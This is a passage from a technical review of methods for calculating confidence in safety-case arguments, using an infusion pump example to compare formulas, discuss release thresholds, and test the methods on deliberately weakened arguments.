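Eighteen observations in favour of a claim and none against give a belief of 0.9 and an uncertainty of 0.1. The assessor also supplies a base rate, which is the probability to assume when there is no evidence. With a base rate of 0.5, half of the uncertainty is added to the belief, so the claim's expected probability is 0.95.

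The method in effect adds the counts for independent sources and averages them for dependent ones. For the pump's hazard 2 scores, adding gives a belief of 0.70 and averaging gives 0.62, while Ayoub and colleagues' rule gave 0.815. Averaging also solves the problem of the duplicated report, since the average of two identical sets of counts is the same set.

Herd and colleagues also ask assessors to judge, for every step of reasoning, how likely the conclusion is if the premise is true and if it is false. Suppose, in plain probabilities, that the premise is 95 per cent likely, and that the conclusion is 90 per cent likely with it and 30 per cent without it. The conclusion is then 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.3, or 87 per cent likely. They treat assumptions in the same way. An assessor can keep "the pump is safe if the hazard list is complete" as a conditional claim throughout the argument, or combine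 it with confidence in the list to get an unconditional figure. In the second case the method marks the assumption as used, so that nobody reduces confidence for it again higher in the argument.

### Weighted averages

Yamamoto's technique, published in 2015, needs the least mathematics. An assessor rates each piece of evidence from −2 (strongly unsatisfied) to 2 (strongly satisfied), with 0 for unknown. A claim supported by one piece of evidence takes that evidence's rating, and a claim supported by several subclaims takes their weighted average. Experts supply the ratings and the weights.

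The published example is a system for managing devices on a local network. Monitoring and access control each have a weight of two-fifths and score 2. Encryption has a weight of one-fifth and scores −2, because the system sends its messages as plain text. The score for security is 0.8 + 0.8 − 0.4 = 1.2, a little better than "satisfied". Yamamoto doesn't give a rule for a claim that rests directly on two pieces of evidence, as the pump's claim about hazard 2 does. A plain average of 0.7 and 0.5 would be 0.6, so the tests would lower confidence even though they mostly support the claim.

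### Matching the formula to the kind of support

In an earlier report, Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) offered two ways to calculate confidence in any step of an argument. An assessor could multiply the confidences in the subclaims or, more cautiously, add up the doubts, as the pump's regulator did to set its minimums. Treating the pump's scores for belief as plain confidences, multiplying gives 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5, or 28 per cent. The doubts are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, which add up to 1 and leave no confidence. Like the other method, multiplying gives low confidence in large arguments even when each part is strong. A hundred independent parts at 99 per cent each give only 37 per cent.

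Both calculations treat every subclaim as one more thing that could go wrong, so adding evidence can never raise the result. That makes sense in logic, where a step is sound only if all its premises are true. But engineers include some subclaims to cover separate hazards and others to check the same thing in two ways.

Bloomfield and Rushby's method of December 2025 considers all the situations in which the main claim would be false. Each subclaim rules out some of them, and confidence in the main claim depends on the total probability of the situations ruled out. The assessor applies the method only after checking that the argument is logically sound.

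At the bottom of the argument, the method distinguishes a measured claim, which states what the evidence is, from a useful claim, which states what it means. A test report might establish the measured claim that the tests exercised a required share of the program. The useful claim might be that the program has no unreachable code, such as leftover debugging routines that a fault could activate. Experts estimate how probable the useful claim is, given the measured one. They also judge the sideclaim, which might be that the testers measured the program that runs and not its source code. Higher up, a step with one subclaim works in much the same way. If the assessor has 80 per cent confidence in the subclaim and 90 per cent in the sideclaim, and discounts the inference by a factor of 0.95, confidence in the claim they support is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95, or 68.4 per cent.

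Steps with several subclaims need different formulas:

When two independent methods check the same claim, the assessor combines this diverse evidence by multiplying the doubts. Suppose testing gives 95 per cent confidence that a program has no unreachable code, and static analysis, which examines the program without running it, gives 90 per cent. The doubts are 5 and 10 per cent, and their product is 0.5 per cent, so the combined confidence is 99.5 per cent. The assessor then multiplies this figure by the confidence in the sideclaim that the methods really are diverse. If that confidence is 90 per cent, the result falls to about 89.5 per cent.

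**Separate hazards.** The assessor averages the confidence in each part of the argument, weighted by concern, as in the earlier example of the pump's two hazards. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, 60 per cent of the concern is about hazard 1 alone, 30 per cent is about hazard 2 alone, and 10 per cent is about everything else, including both hazards at once. Confidence in the three parts is 90, 95 and 80 per cent, which gives a weighted average of 90.5 per cent. Multiplying this by the 99 per cent confidence that the division is complete gives 89.6 per cent.

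When evidence overlaps, one subclaim may rule out only what another already rules out. A conservative calculation therefore uses the highest confidence in any single subclaim and adds nothing for the others.

Some subclaims form a sequence, in which each matters only if the one before it holds. In an example from *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, the claim is that the developer will take a dangerous AI function out of service within a week. The developer must detect a new kind of cyber attack within a day (48 per cent confidence), update the safety case within five days (81 per cent), and take the system offline within another day (56 per cent). The assessor multiplies these figures to get 21.8 per cent. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this old calculation exactly right here, because each later figure is the confidence that a step will succeed given that the earlier steps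 did.

For the pump, the new method gives hazard 2 a confidence of 1 − 0.3 × 0.5, or 85 per cent, if the fault tree and the tests are independent. Weighting the two hazards equally then gives 82.5 per cent for the main claim, before any allowance for sideclaims. The old methods gave 28 per cent and zero.

Bloomfield and Rushby show how much the choice of formula matters by applying several to subclaims at 90, 85 and 80 per cent:

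| How the subclaims relate | Calculation | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown (most cautious) | Add the doubts | 55% |
| All required, independent | Multiply the confidences | 61.2% |
| In sequence | Multiply 90%, 89% and 95% | 76.1% |
| Separate, equal weights | Average | 85% |
| Separate, weights of 50%, 30% and 20% | Weighted average | 86.5% |
| Completely overlapping | Take the highest | 90% |
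| Diverse and independent | Multiply the doubts | 99.7% |

The figures for subclaims in sequence are higher because confidence in each later subclaim rises once the earlier ones hold. Remaining doubt ranges from 45 per cent to 0.3 per cent across the rows, so the assessor's choice of row can matter more than the evidence. The method makes that choice visible, but experts still have to make it. They also supply the confidence in evidence and assumptions, the weights for separate hazards, and any discount for the inference. For steps with more complicated dependencies, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a Bayesian network.

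### When evidence overlaps

Multiplying doubts gives the largest gains in confidence and depends most on the subclaims being independent. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that two subclaims, each with 49 per cent confidence, give 74 per cent if they are independent. The result is 49 per cent if they overlap completely and 98 per cent if they rule out entirely different problems.

They correctly say that there is more room for this error when confidence in each subclaim is low, but it can matter just as much for a release decision when confidence is high. With testing at 95 per cent and static analysis at 90 per cent, the combined confidence lies between 95 and 100 per cent. The pump's release rule required 99.1 per cent, so the pump would pass if the two methods were independent (99.5 per cent) and fail if they overlapped completely (95 per cent).

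Even a small shared weakness can lower the combined confidence. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that both methods rest on the same mistaken requirement, and that they are otherwise independent. The total doubt about each method is unchanged, at 5 and 10 per cent, but the combined confidence falls from 99.5 to 98.6 per cent. Most of the remaining doubt now comes from the shared mistake, so further testing against the same requirement would hardly help, and the engineers would do better to have someone else check it.

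With 90 per cent confidence in the sideclaim about diversity, Bloomfield and Rushby's formula also gives a questionable result: 89.5 per cent, which is less than the 95 per cent from testing alone. In their calculation, diversity therefore lowers confidence, though they take the result to show that it adds little when the sideclaim is weak. The formula gives no credit if the sideclaim is false. But if the sideclaim concerns only whether the methods are diverse, an assessor who finds that they overlap completely still has the evidence from testing. Weighting the two possibilities gives 0.9 × 99.5 + 0.1 × 95, or about 99 per cent. Multiplying by confidence in the sideclaim makes more sense when its failure would undermine the whole step, as a missing hazard might.

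### Words and rules instead of probabilities

Hafver and colleagues treat a failed sideclaim differently. In their three-valued logic, a claim takes the value of its supporting argument (true, false or uncertain) if the sideclaim is true. Otherwise the claim is uncertain, because an invalid step gives no reason to accept or reject it. Their example is a machine-learning tool that finds cracks in photographs. The tool matched human experts looking at the same images, but experts might find more cracks when they inspect the real structure. Until that doubt is resolved, the main claim is uncertain however good the test results are.

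The rule has a probabilistic version, which counts an invalid step as 50 per cent instead of zero. For the testing and static analysis above, it would give 94.6 per cent. The method's designers advise against using this version because they designed the method to avoid false precision. Experts judge whether each claim at the bottom of the argument has strong enough support, and which assumptions somebody can control.

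*Certus* (2025), a language designed by Diemert and Weber, lets assessors express confidence in words and write their own rules for combining it. It has nine levels of belief, from "reject" through "uncertain" to "certain". Each level is a fuzzy set, a range on a scale of belief with gradual edges, so a value can belong partly to "high" and partly to the next level. For the pump, an assessor could write that confidence in the main claim is the lower of the confidences for the two hazards. This would serve the same purpose as the release rule's minimum for each hazard. The assessor could also write a rule for each combination of levels, or use a built-in function that roughly averages them. Assessors can also set a claim's level directly and ignore the argument beneath it, although the designers discourage this.

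### How many judgements the techniques need

All of these techniques need many judgements for a full-sized argument. *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (Diemert and Weber, 2026) counts them for Hobbs and Lloyd's networks, a recent Dempster–Shafer method and *Certus*. For a step with two subclaims, the network needs four inputs: the type of combination, a factor for each subclaim, and an allowance for doubts that the subclaims don't cover. The Dempster–Shafer method needs seven, because its inputs cover both the effect of each subclaim being true and the effect of its being false. In *Certus*, writing a rule for every combination of levels would take 81 entries, but using a built-in function takes only one choice.

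An argument of about 350 nodes, roughly the average size in six published cases, would take an estimated 13 hours with *Certus*, 14 with the network and 26 with the Dempster–Shafer method, if software fills in sensible defaults for four steps out of five. These times come from a model, not from measurements of people at work. The model assumes five minutes for each judgement about evidence and 30 seconds for each judgement about how to combine claims.

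Judging the evidence takes most of that time. With about 130 pieces, one five-minute judgement on each comes to 11 hours, and the Dempster–Shafer method requires two judgements per piece. Diemert and Weber point out that some checks take seconds, such as confirming that somebody approved a document, while others need a long review. An assessor would need far more than five minutes to work through the pump's formal verification, or to decide whether its fault tree and tests share a mistaken assumption.

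## What published techniques say about when to release

Using a confidence figure to decide on release requires a sufficiency test, a rule that turns an assessment of the argument into "sufficient" or "not sufficient". In their 2016 survey for NASA, Graydon and Holloway recorded whether each technique came with such a test. They found that almost none did, although most of the techniques' designers had deployment or certification in mind.

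### How the survey worked

Graydon and Holloway tried to find as many techniques as they could. They searched the web and the main computing and engineering databases, set up alerts for terms such as "safety case", followed references from paper to paper and looked through the writings of selected researchers. They found twelve techniques in fifteen papers published between 1999 and 2015.

They point out that their search was not systematic, so the survey can't show what share of all techniques lack a test, and they may have missed a paper that contains one. The survey is better evidence about the twelve techniques it covers. For each one, they recorded the designers' claims and evidence, then tried to reproduce the worked example, and they succeeded at least in part for ten. Anyone who rebuilt a calculation through to its final figure would probably have noticed an instruction about what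 to do with that figure.

All the designers of these techniques start from the need to know how much confidence an argument justifies. Graydon and Holloway list eight techniques that seem intended for deciding whether a system is safe or secure enough to deploy, although they give the number as seven in their summary. Duan and colleagues, for example, start from systems that must be certified before anyone may operate or sell them. Hobbs and Lloyd want to convince a company's managers, customers and auditors.

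Besides the techniques of Ayoub and colleagues, Denney and colleagues, Hobbs and Lloyd, and Yamamoto, the twelve include one by Cyra and Górski, one by Guo and one from SERENE, a project that applied Bayesian networks to safety. Teams led by Duan, Guiochet, Nair, Zeng and Zhao designed the other five. The third column below follows the list of eight:

| Technique | Form of the result | Intended for deployment or certification? | Sufficiency test |
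|---|---|---|---|
| Ayoub and colleagues | Belief, disbelief and uncertainty | Yes | Implied only |
| Cyra and Górski | A verdict, with a level of confidence in it | Not stated | None |
| Denney and colleagues | Probabilities of five bands of confidence | Not stated | None |
| Duan and colleagues | Belief, disbelief and uncertainty | Yes | None |
| Guiochet and colleagues | Belief and uncertainty | Yes | None |
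| Guo | Probability | Yes | None |
| Hobbs and Lloyd | Probability | Yes | None |
| Nair and colleagues | Belief spread over five levels | Yes | None |
| SERENE | Probabilities of different levels of safety | Yes | Survey records no verdict |
| Yamamoto | Score from −2 to 2 | No, for designing architectures | None |
| Zeng and colleagues | Belief spread over five levels | Yes | None |
| Zhao and colleagues | Probability | Not stated | None |

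Ayoub and colleagues come closest to a test. They rejected one version of their argument because its uncertainty was too high relative to belief, but they do not specify how far belief must exceed uncertainty.

The comparison also leaves out disbelief. In one variant that Graydon and Holloway worked out, service records show a hazard occurring far more often than claimed in the argument. The claim that this hazard is rare enough gets a belief of 0.326, a disbelief of 0.660 and an uncertainty of 0.014. Belief is more than twenty times uncertainty, so a test using only those two figures would accept the claim even though the evidence mostly contradicts it.

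Cyra and Górski don't specify which assessments on their scale are good enough for release. Each assessment combines a verdict, ranging from "rejectable" through "opposable" and "tolerable" to "acceptable", with one of six levels of confidence. A regulator would have to guess whether "acceptable" with low confidence is better or worse than "tolerable" with high confidence.

Hobbs and Lloyd warn that the first result will probably "not be to the liking of the analyst" because the level of assurance may be too low. They advise the analyst to find out where more evidence would raise that level most. They leave the analyst to choose the minimum acceptable level, and an analyst who chooses it after seeing the result could stop collecting evidence whenever that was convenient.

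### Why the omission matters

Graydon and Holloway list "unspecified decision procedures" among the problems that several techniques share. They imagine a technique that gives 80 per cent confidence, or "high" on a scale that continues to "very high" and "certain". Without a decision procedure, readers can't tell whether this confidence is too little, just enough or more than enough to release the system.

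All three are possible, depending on the losses. If an unsafe release and a needless delay are equally bad, the confidence threshold is 50 per cent, and 80 per cent confidence is ample. If an unsafe release is four times as bad, the threshold is exactly 80 per cent. If it is a hundred times as bad, the threshold is 99 per cent, and the 20 per cent doubt left by the argument is twenty times what the regulator can accept.

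The omission also makes it hard for other researchers to judge whether a technique works. Cyra and Górski compared their technique's results with the judgements of 31 Master's students and found that the two typically differed by 0.66 to 1.10 categories. A difference of one category changes the decision only if the two results fall on opposite sides of the release threshold. Cyra and Górski set no threshold, so nobody can work out from the experiment how often their technique would lead to a different decision.

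Graydon and Holloway suggest checking whether different people get similar results from the same argument, whether different acceptable arguments for the same system give similar results, and whether systems with higher calculated confidence have fewer accidents. With enough old safety cases, a researcher could also try many thresholds and count the unsafe releases and needless refusals that each would have caused. But those cases would be hard to collect, because accidents are rare and most safety arguments are confidential. The researcher would also have to check the chosen threshold on new cases, since it might fit only the old ones.

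### Why designers leave out the test

Graydon and Holloway suggest a reason for only one of the omissions. They are not surprised that Yamamoto's technique has no test for releasing a finished system, because it is for assessing architectures. An engineer choosing between two designs, or looking for the weakest part of an argument, only needs to compare the figures. That reason doesn't excuse the omission in techniques designed with deployment or certification in mind.

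Those designers may not have known how serious a failure would be. Confidence of 95 per cent might be enough for a device that can cause only minor injuries but far too little for a nuclear reactor. That is a good reason not to publish one number for every system, but it doesn't explain why they left out a formula into which users could put their own losses or tolerated risk. In 2007, before ten of the twelve techniques appeared, Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright worked out how much confidence an expert needs to support a target failure probability.

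The designers could also have set a threshold for their own worked examples, where they knew roughly how bad a failure would be. Ayoub and colleagues' example concerns catastrophic hazards, and Duan and colleagues' example concerns an airport X-ray machine that could expose people to too much radiation. Designers made up other inputs. Zhao and colleagues, for instance, call one of their own probability tables "very arbitrary". A made-up threshold would have been no worse than these inputs, and it would have shown readers how to use the result.

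Uncalibrated scales are a more serious obstacle. If a technique were well calibrated, about four in five of the claims to which it gave 80 per cent confidence would be true. Graydon and Holloway found no study that checked this for any of the twelve techniques. Different techniques can also give very different figures for the same evidence, ranging from zero to 82.5 per cent for the infusion pump. With a threshold of 80 per cent, the choice of technique would decide whether the pump was released. A threshold therefore has to be set for a particular technique.

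Verbal scales can be too coarse for a demanding threshold. Denney and colleagues' top band, "very high", runs from 80 to 100 per cent, but the pump's release rule requires 99.1 per cent. A pump at 99.9 per cent and a pump at 85 per cent would both be rated "very high", but the first would pass and the second, with 150 times as much doubt, would fail.

Nair and colleagues' method has a different problem, which is how it converts numbers into words. In their example, 73 per cent of the belief is in the top two of five levels, yet they report the result as "medium" because they use the median. Graydon and Holloway conclude that this procedure would give "medium" for every argument. If so, setting a release threshold on that scale would mean releasing either every system or none.

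Designers who don't know what their technique's numbers mean are right not to set a threshold for them. But they should recommend the technique only for comparing arguments or finding weak points, and warn readers not to base a release decision on the result.

Designers can reasonably leave the losses and the tolerated risk to the regulator, because a regulator answers to the public for the risks it accepts and a researcher doesn't. But the regulator still needs to know how to compare the technique's result with the threshold. Suppose the regulator requires 85 per cent confidence, and Ayoub and colleagues' method gives the pump a belief of 0.807 and an uncertainty of 0.087. The pump fails with 80.7 per cent confidence if the uncertainty counts against it, but passes with 89.4 per cent if the uncertainty counts in its favour. The scale's designers are best placed to explain which comparison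 makes sense.

### Proposals since the survey

Later researchers have been more open about the need for a threshold. In *A probabilistic model of belief in safety cases*, Nešić, Nyberg and Gallina (2021) explain that an assessor can treat a claim as true if the calculated belief in it exceeds a predefined threshold. They say the same idea underlies earlier techniques, including several for which Graydon and Holloway had found no test.

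Their own technique uses a Bayesian network to calculate a lower limit on belief. It counts only the case in which every premise is true and the reasoning is sound, and ignores the chance that the claim is true in other cases. This limit therefore falls as the argument grows. In their example, belief in the main safety claim is 0.81 with two hazards and 0.56 with twenty, even though the evidence for each hazard is equally strong.

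Nešić and colleagues do not give a value for the threshold, and they leave a model for calculating it to future work. They suspect that it differs between companies, systems and stages of development. In their view, it must depend on how complex the system is and on the numbers that assessors assign to words such as "high". A company might also need a separate threshold early on, to decide whether a safety concept is good enough to start building the system.

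It isn't clear that a more complex system should have a lower threshold. If belief falls only because the calculation is cautious, a lower threshold could correct for that. But if twenty hazards leave more room for error than two, a lower threshold would let through systems that are more likely to be unsafe. Nešić and colleagues defend the drop from 0.81 to 0.56 as realistic, which is a reason not to lower the threshold to compensate. The required confidence should depend on how much harm a wrong decision would do, and the number of hazards is a poor measure of that.

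One published method starts from the safety case of a system already known to be safe and sets the release threshold below the belief calculated for that system. This gives only an upper limit on the threshold. If the safe system scores 0.56, a threshold of 0.5 would let it through, but so would 0.1, which might also let through many unsafe systems. To find a lower limit, researchers would also need safety cases for systems that turned out to be unsafe, such as the Nimrod. A safe system can also have a poor safety case, and starting from such a case would make the threshold too low.

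Their comments on their own examples narrow the range only a little. When evidence is missing for one of the twenty hazards, belief falls to 0.057, and they think an assessor should reject the claim. In another example belief is 0.6, which they say certainly does not suggest that the claim is false, but a claim can be more likely true than false and still not justify a release. The two figures are more than half the scale apart.

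Bloomfield and Rushby also accept, in their report of December 2025, that somebody has to set a threshold to balance cost against confidence. They observe that people often do this informally, if they state a threshold at all, and they don't propose a value. In their method, assessors first check that the argument is logically sound and deal with its defeaters. The calculated confidence supplements that verdict. It can help assessors compare arguments, see where more work is needed and justify less evidence for the less dangerous parts of a system. Somebody still has to decide how much less confidence is acceptable for those parts, and the chain-of-confidence formula in their report could help.

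The logical check also depends on a threshold. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss an argument with the sideclaim that the hazard list is complete. If confidence in the sideclaim were only 0.01 per cent, they would reject the argument as unsound, because nobody could judge the sideclaim to be true. At 85 per cent, they go ahead and calculate 76.5 per cent confidence in the main claim, which they consider appropriate. They do not specify how much confidence an assessor needs to call a sideclaim true, or whether 76.5 per cent would be enough for release.

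Hafver and colleagues do provide a sufficiency test that needs no number. Under it, an assessor should not accept an argument in which any uncertainty remains. The makers can respond by refining the argument or by making its conclusion depend on an assumption that somebody can control. In the crack-detection example, the assessor is willing to assume that the photographs cover at least the area planned for physical inspection, because the people doing the inspection can check this.

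This test moves the difficult judgement to the bottom of the argument. Before calling a claim true, the assessor must decide that the body of evidence is "large enough and representative enough" for a reliable conclusion. Two assessors could agree on every test result and still disagree on whether a claim is true or uncertain.

Banning all remaining uncertainty could also discourage makers from including extra evidence. Suppose that either the pump's fault tree analysis or its test results could establish the claim about hazard 2 alone. If the analysis does so and the test results are inconclusive, the claim is true in three-valued logic. The ban would still block the release because the test results are uncertain, but the makers could get round it by leaving them out of the safety case. Hafver and colleagues have not yet tried their method on real cases.

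Kaur's 2026 paper on testing AI models shows how a researcher can propose a threshold while leaving the regulator to choose the ratio of losses and the starting odds. But the calculation applies to the evidence as a whole. To use it with a technique that combines the parts of a safety argument, a regulator would first need to know that the technique's figures were calibrated.

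## Testing calculated confidence on arguments that should fail

An assessor can test a technique for calculating confidence on a single argument by weakening the argument in a way that should obviously lower confidence, such as removing the evidence about one hazard, and seeing how far the calculated figure falls. This is quicker than checking whether the technique is calibrated, which would require the records of many systems.

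Graydon and Holloway tested the twelve techniques in their survey on arguments that should fail. They started from the designers' own examples, changed as little as possible, and kept the original weights and formulas where they could, so that nobody could blame the results on misuse. Nine techniques gave implausible results. The other three could not be tested fairly. Guo's paper and the one by Guiochet and colleagues have no reproducible worked example, and the statements in Hobbs and Lloyd's example were too unclear to vary sensibly.

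One bad result is enough to show that a regulator can't rely on the calculated confidence alone, though it doesn't show how often the technique goes wrong. Graydon and Holloway suggest trying the same extreme cases on any new technique.

### Strong evidence can hide a missing piece

Graydon and Holloway enlarged the infusion pump's argument from two hazards to 21 and scored it with Ayoub and colleagues' method. Formal verification supports the claims about the first 20 hazards, and belief in each claim is 0.8. The fault tree and tests support the claim about the last hazard, and belief in it is 0.815. If the 21 claims have equal weight, belief in the main safety claim is (20 × 0.8 + 0.815) / 21, or 0.801.

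Now suppose the engineers typed the wrong premises into the theorem prover for hazard 20, so the proof doesn't establish what they thought it did. Belief in that claim drops to 0.05 and disbelief rises to 0.9. Belief in the main claim falls only slightly, to (19 × 0.8 + 0.05 + 0.815) / 21 = 0.765, even though the makers have no good evidence that they have dealt with one of the pump's hazards. With 100 hazards it would fall even less, by 0.0075.

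A broken proof is arguably missing evidence rather than evidence against the claim, and Graydon and Holloway also tried scoring it that way. Belief was again 0.765, and uncertainty rose only from 0.099 to 0.137.

Four other techniques gave similar results:

- Zeng and colleagues' example concerns engine software with four safety requirements. With strong evidence for all four, 98.8 per cent of the belief falls in the "very high confidence" category. With very low confidence in one requirement, 97.3 per cent still does.
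- In Denney and colleagues' example, observing that the airspeed probe fails too often lowers confidence in the main claim only from "high" to "medium".
- Duan and colleagues' method gives equal belief and disbelief, 0.49 each, when a strong proof says that the X-ray machine's software is correct and a test fails. Adding a fairly weak code inspection that finds nothing tips the balance to 0.51 against 0.47.
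- Yamamoto's score for safety falls from 2 to 1.85, still "strongly satisfied", when the only evidence about one of ten hazards is the responsible engineer's opinion that it probably isn't under control.

A failed test can have an innocent cause, such as a tester misreading a requirement. In the X-ray example, the failure could also come from a wrongly set compiler option, which neither the proof nor the inspection would reveal. Engineers need to find out which it is, but somebody may cite the high overall confidence figure as a reason not to investigate.

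### Changing how the hazards are counted

The number of hazards in a safety case depends partly on how engineers choose to divide them. They can list "the pump delivers too much of the drug" as one hazard or split it into several. Splitting it changes neither the pump nor the evidence, so it shouldn't change confidence much.

To test this, Graydon and Holloway merged hazards 1 to 19 of the damaged argument into a single hazard with the same belief of 0.8, which left only three hazards. In their 2016 memorandum, they report a belief of 0.079 and an uncertainty of 0.868 for the main claim, and conclude that the merger turns an acceptable argument into an unacceptable one.

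These figures contain an arithmetic mistake. The three beliefs, 0.8, 0.05 and 0.815, add up to 1.665. Dividing by 3 gives 0.555, but the memorandum's 0.079 comes from dividing by 21, the old number of hazards. The disbelief figure contains the same mistake, and the uncertainty of 0.868 is what remains after subtracting both figures from 1.

| Argument | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
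| 21 hazards, all supported | 0.801 | 0.101 | 0.099 |
| 21 hazards, one unsupported | 0.765 | 0.139 | 0.096 |
| 3 hazards, one unsupported (as published) | 0.079 | 0.053 | 0.868 |
| 3 hazards, one unsupported (corrected) | 0.555 | 0.370 | 0.075 |

Merging the hazards still lowers belief by 0.21, which is a lot for a change in how hazards are grouped. But the decision no longer switches from accept to reject, because Ayoub and colleagues' implied test compares uncertainty with belief, and belief is about eight times uncertainty before the merger and about seven times after it.

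The test performs worse with the mistake corrected. It ignores disbelief, so it now accepts an argument with a disbelief of 0.370.

Graydon and Holloway published a journal version of their study in 2017. Nešić and colleagues cite both versions without mentioning the mistake. They also describe the example the wrong way round, with high belief when there are few hazards and low belief when there are many.

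The number of hazards also affects the score in Yamamoto's technique, and here the published arithmetic is correct. Merging nine well-supported hazards into one lowers the score for safety from 1.85 to 1.25, which changes the rating from "strongly satisfied" to "satisfied".

In both techniques, the problem comes from giving every listed hazard the same weight. If the merged hazard kept the combined weight of the 19 it replaced, belief in the pump would stay at 0.765. The designers used equal weights in every example where they gave weights for hazards, and Graydon and Holloway point out that this makes sense only if each hazard matters equally to safety. Better weights would make the figure stable, but it could still be high when 20 hazards are well supported and one is unsupported.

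### Inputs that hardly affect the result

Zhao and colleagues give an example argument that a system is safe because its makers have eliminated hazards A and B. Their Bayesian network gives 89.5 per cent confidence in safety when confidence in the completeness of the hazard list is 85 per cent. Graydon and Holloway found that confidence in safety is 90.0 per cent when confidence in completeness is 99.9 per cent, and 86.4 per cent when it is only 0.1 per cent. The network therefore gives fairly high confidence in safety even when someone is almost certain that the list is incomplete.

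The network's probability table explains this. Confidence in safety is the 90 per cent confidence that the makers eliminated the known hazards, multiplied by the probability that the argument's premises are adequate. An incomplete list matters only if the missing information was obtainable, and even then the premises have an 80 per cent chance of being adequate. The published results imply a 20 per cent chance that the information was obtainable. A worthless list therefore takes away only 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 per cent, of the confidence. (The memorandum's table of inputs lists this chance as 85 per cent, which doesn't reproduce the results. It would give 74.7 per cent confidence in safety, still far too high.)

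An assessor can find a limit like this by setting each input to zero in turn. In Duan and colleagues' example, the completeness of the hazard list appears only as a background note, so it has no effect on the calculation.

Calculated confidence can also stay high when the evidence is about the wrong system. In Graydon and Holloway's reconstruction of Denney and colleagues' example, the input for whether the context is appropriate has only an eighth of the total weight. Even if all the evidence came from a different aircraft, that input could lower the average by at most an eighth of the scale.

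In Nair and colleagues' technique, the checklist for a hazard log covers whether someone independent verified the log, whether the team's manager is identified, whether there are attendance records for the hazard workshops, and whether there is information on the staff's competence. Graydon and Holloway imagine two engineers with a long, well-documented history of incompetence. They work independently, a manager has recorded this, and they have attended the training. The answer to every checklist question is "absolutely", so the technique gives very high confidence in their hazard log.

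The SERENE project's network also loses information because it combines how often a system fails with how severe its failures are, without recording which failures are the severe ones. Graydon and Holloway made up two systems with the same four failure frequencies and the same four severities. In the first system, the worst failure is among the rarest, and in the second it is the most common. The second system has about a million times the risk of the first, but the network gives both the same safety rating.

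### Small doubts about many hazards

Cyra and Górski's method errs in the opposite direction. For claims that must all be true, it converts verbal ratings into numbers and multiplies them. Graydon and Holloway ran the designers' software on an argument with 20 hazards. They were always certain of the reasoning and had very high confidence in the hazard list, and they varied only the claims that each hazard was under control:

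| Confidence that each hazard is under control | Confidence that the system is safe |
|---|---|
| 19 certain, 1 very high | Very high |
| 4 certain, 13 very high, 3 high | Very low |
| 4 certain, 1 very high, 15 high | None |
| 19 certain, 1 very low | Very low |
| 19 certain, strong evidence against 1 | None |

Graydon and Holloway consider it implausible that such small doubts should add up to very low confidence. Whether it is implausible depends on what probability "very high" stands for, which the verbal scale doesn't specify. If the doubts are independent and "very high" means 95 per cent, the chance that all 20 hazards are under control is only 36 per cent, and a regulator should be worried. If it means 99.9 per cent, the chance is 98 per cent.

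Their other objection, which is harder to answer, is that a system with ordinary doubts about 16 hazards gets the same "very low" rating as a system with almost no evidence about one hazard. No threshold on this scale can accept the first system and reject the second. The memorandum's summary lists this method among six that hide missing evidence, but the table shows the opposite, since a lack of evidence about one hazard is enough to lower the whole system's rating to "very low".

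### Checking the logic before calculating

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their method would never calculate confidence for most of these arguments, because assessors must first judge every subclaim and sideclaim true. The broken proof for hazard 20 would stop the assessment, and so would a hazard list that almost certainly has gaps. When assessors do calculate confidence, the hazard list has its full effect on the result, and Bloomfield and Rushby's method gives 76.5 per cent confidence in safety, compared with 89.5 per cent from Zhao and colleagues' network.

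This is a good answer to the examples as written, but the protection comes from the logical check, not from the formulas. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that their formulas, like most others, are not very sensitive to one weak subclaim among many. The abstract of their March 2026 revision states that the method is "not susceptible" to the counterexamples. That is true only for people who carry out the whole procedure, because the formulas alone still have the same problem.

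The logical check still depends on how much confidence an assessor needs to call a claim true, which Bloomfield and Rushby leave open. Suppose the assessor has 99 per cent confidence in the claims about 20 of the pump's hazards and 70 per cent in the claim about the remaining one. With equal weights, the average is 97.6 per cent. If 70 per cent is enough to call a claim true, the argument is sound and scores 97.6 per cent, but if it isn't, the argument fails and gets no score. The pump's release rule sets this threshold at 99.8 per cent.

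Even with a fairly strict threshold, assessors can accept a weak argument. Suppose they count a claim as true when their confidence in it is at least 95 per cent, and an argument has 20 independent subclaims at exactly that level. Each subclaim counts as true, and the main claim follows logically from all of them, but the chance that they are all true is only 36 per cent. Philosophers call this the preface paradox, after an author who believes every sentence in a book and still expects the book to contain a mistake. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest using their earlier methods, multiplying confidences or adding doubts, as a supplementary warning, and either method would flag this argument.

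They could answer that "true" means more than a high probability. An argument is sound in their sense only if no credible new information would change the assessment. This demanding standard rightly makes people look for problems before they calculate. But the assessors still have to notice the problem and decide what is credible. The defects in the counterexamples are obvious, but those in the Nimrod's safety case were not obvious to its reviewers. The same confident people might well have passed it even if they had done a logical check.

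Bloomfield and Rushby also reject the criticism about counting hazards. In their version of it, two subclaims have 95 and 50 per cent confidence, which averages 72.5 per cent. Replacing the stronger subclaim with ten smaller ones at 95 per cent each raises the average to 90.9 per cent. They call this contrived because a good argument divides naturally into parts. They also argue that confidence in the parts would change. If a test campaign were split into ten, for example, each small campaign would justify less confidence than the whole.

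That works for splitting evidence, but not for splitting a claim. A proof that the pump's software can never deliver an overdose also shows that the software can't do so at night or during a battery change. Each of these narrower claims is at least as likely to be true as the broad one, so confidence in the parts doesn't fall. The weights in Bloomfield and Rushby's method are a better defence. If the stronger subclaim carries half the concern, each of its ten parts should carry a twentieth, and the result stays at 72.5 per cent.

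A method that handles the counterexamples correctly can still produce a final percentage that means little. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* reports that Bloomfield and Rushby gave little weight to the absolute values their earlier method produced for claims high in an argument, and advised using them only for comparison. A regulator therefore can't test such a figure against a threshold of 99.1 per cent.

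### Running the counterexamples on a new method

Nešić and colleagues answered the criticism by testing their own method on versions of the same counterexamples. They built a safety case with two hazards and chose inputs that gave a belief similar to the 0.8 in the earlier studies. They then enlarged it to 20 hazards and damaged it in several ways:

| Change to the argument with 20 hazards | Lower limit on belief |
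|---|---|
| None | 0.56 |
| Evidence about one hazard missing | 0.057 |
| Evidence against one hazard's control | 0.057 |
| Very low confidence in the hazard list | 0.063 |
| Small doubts about most hazards, larger doubt about one | 0.60 |
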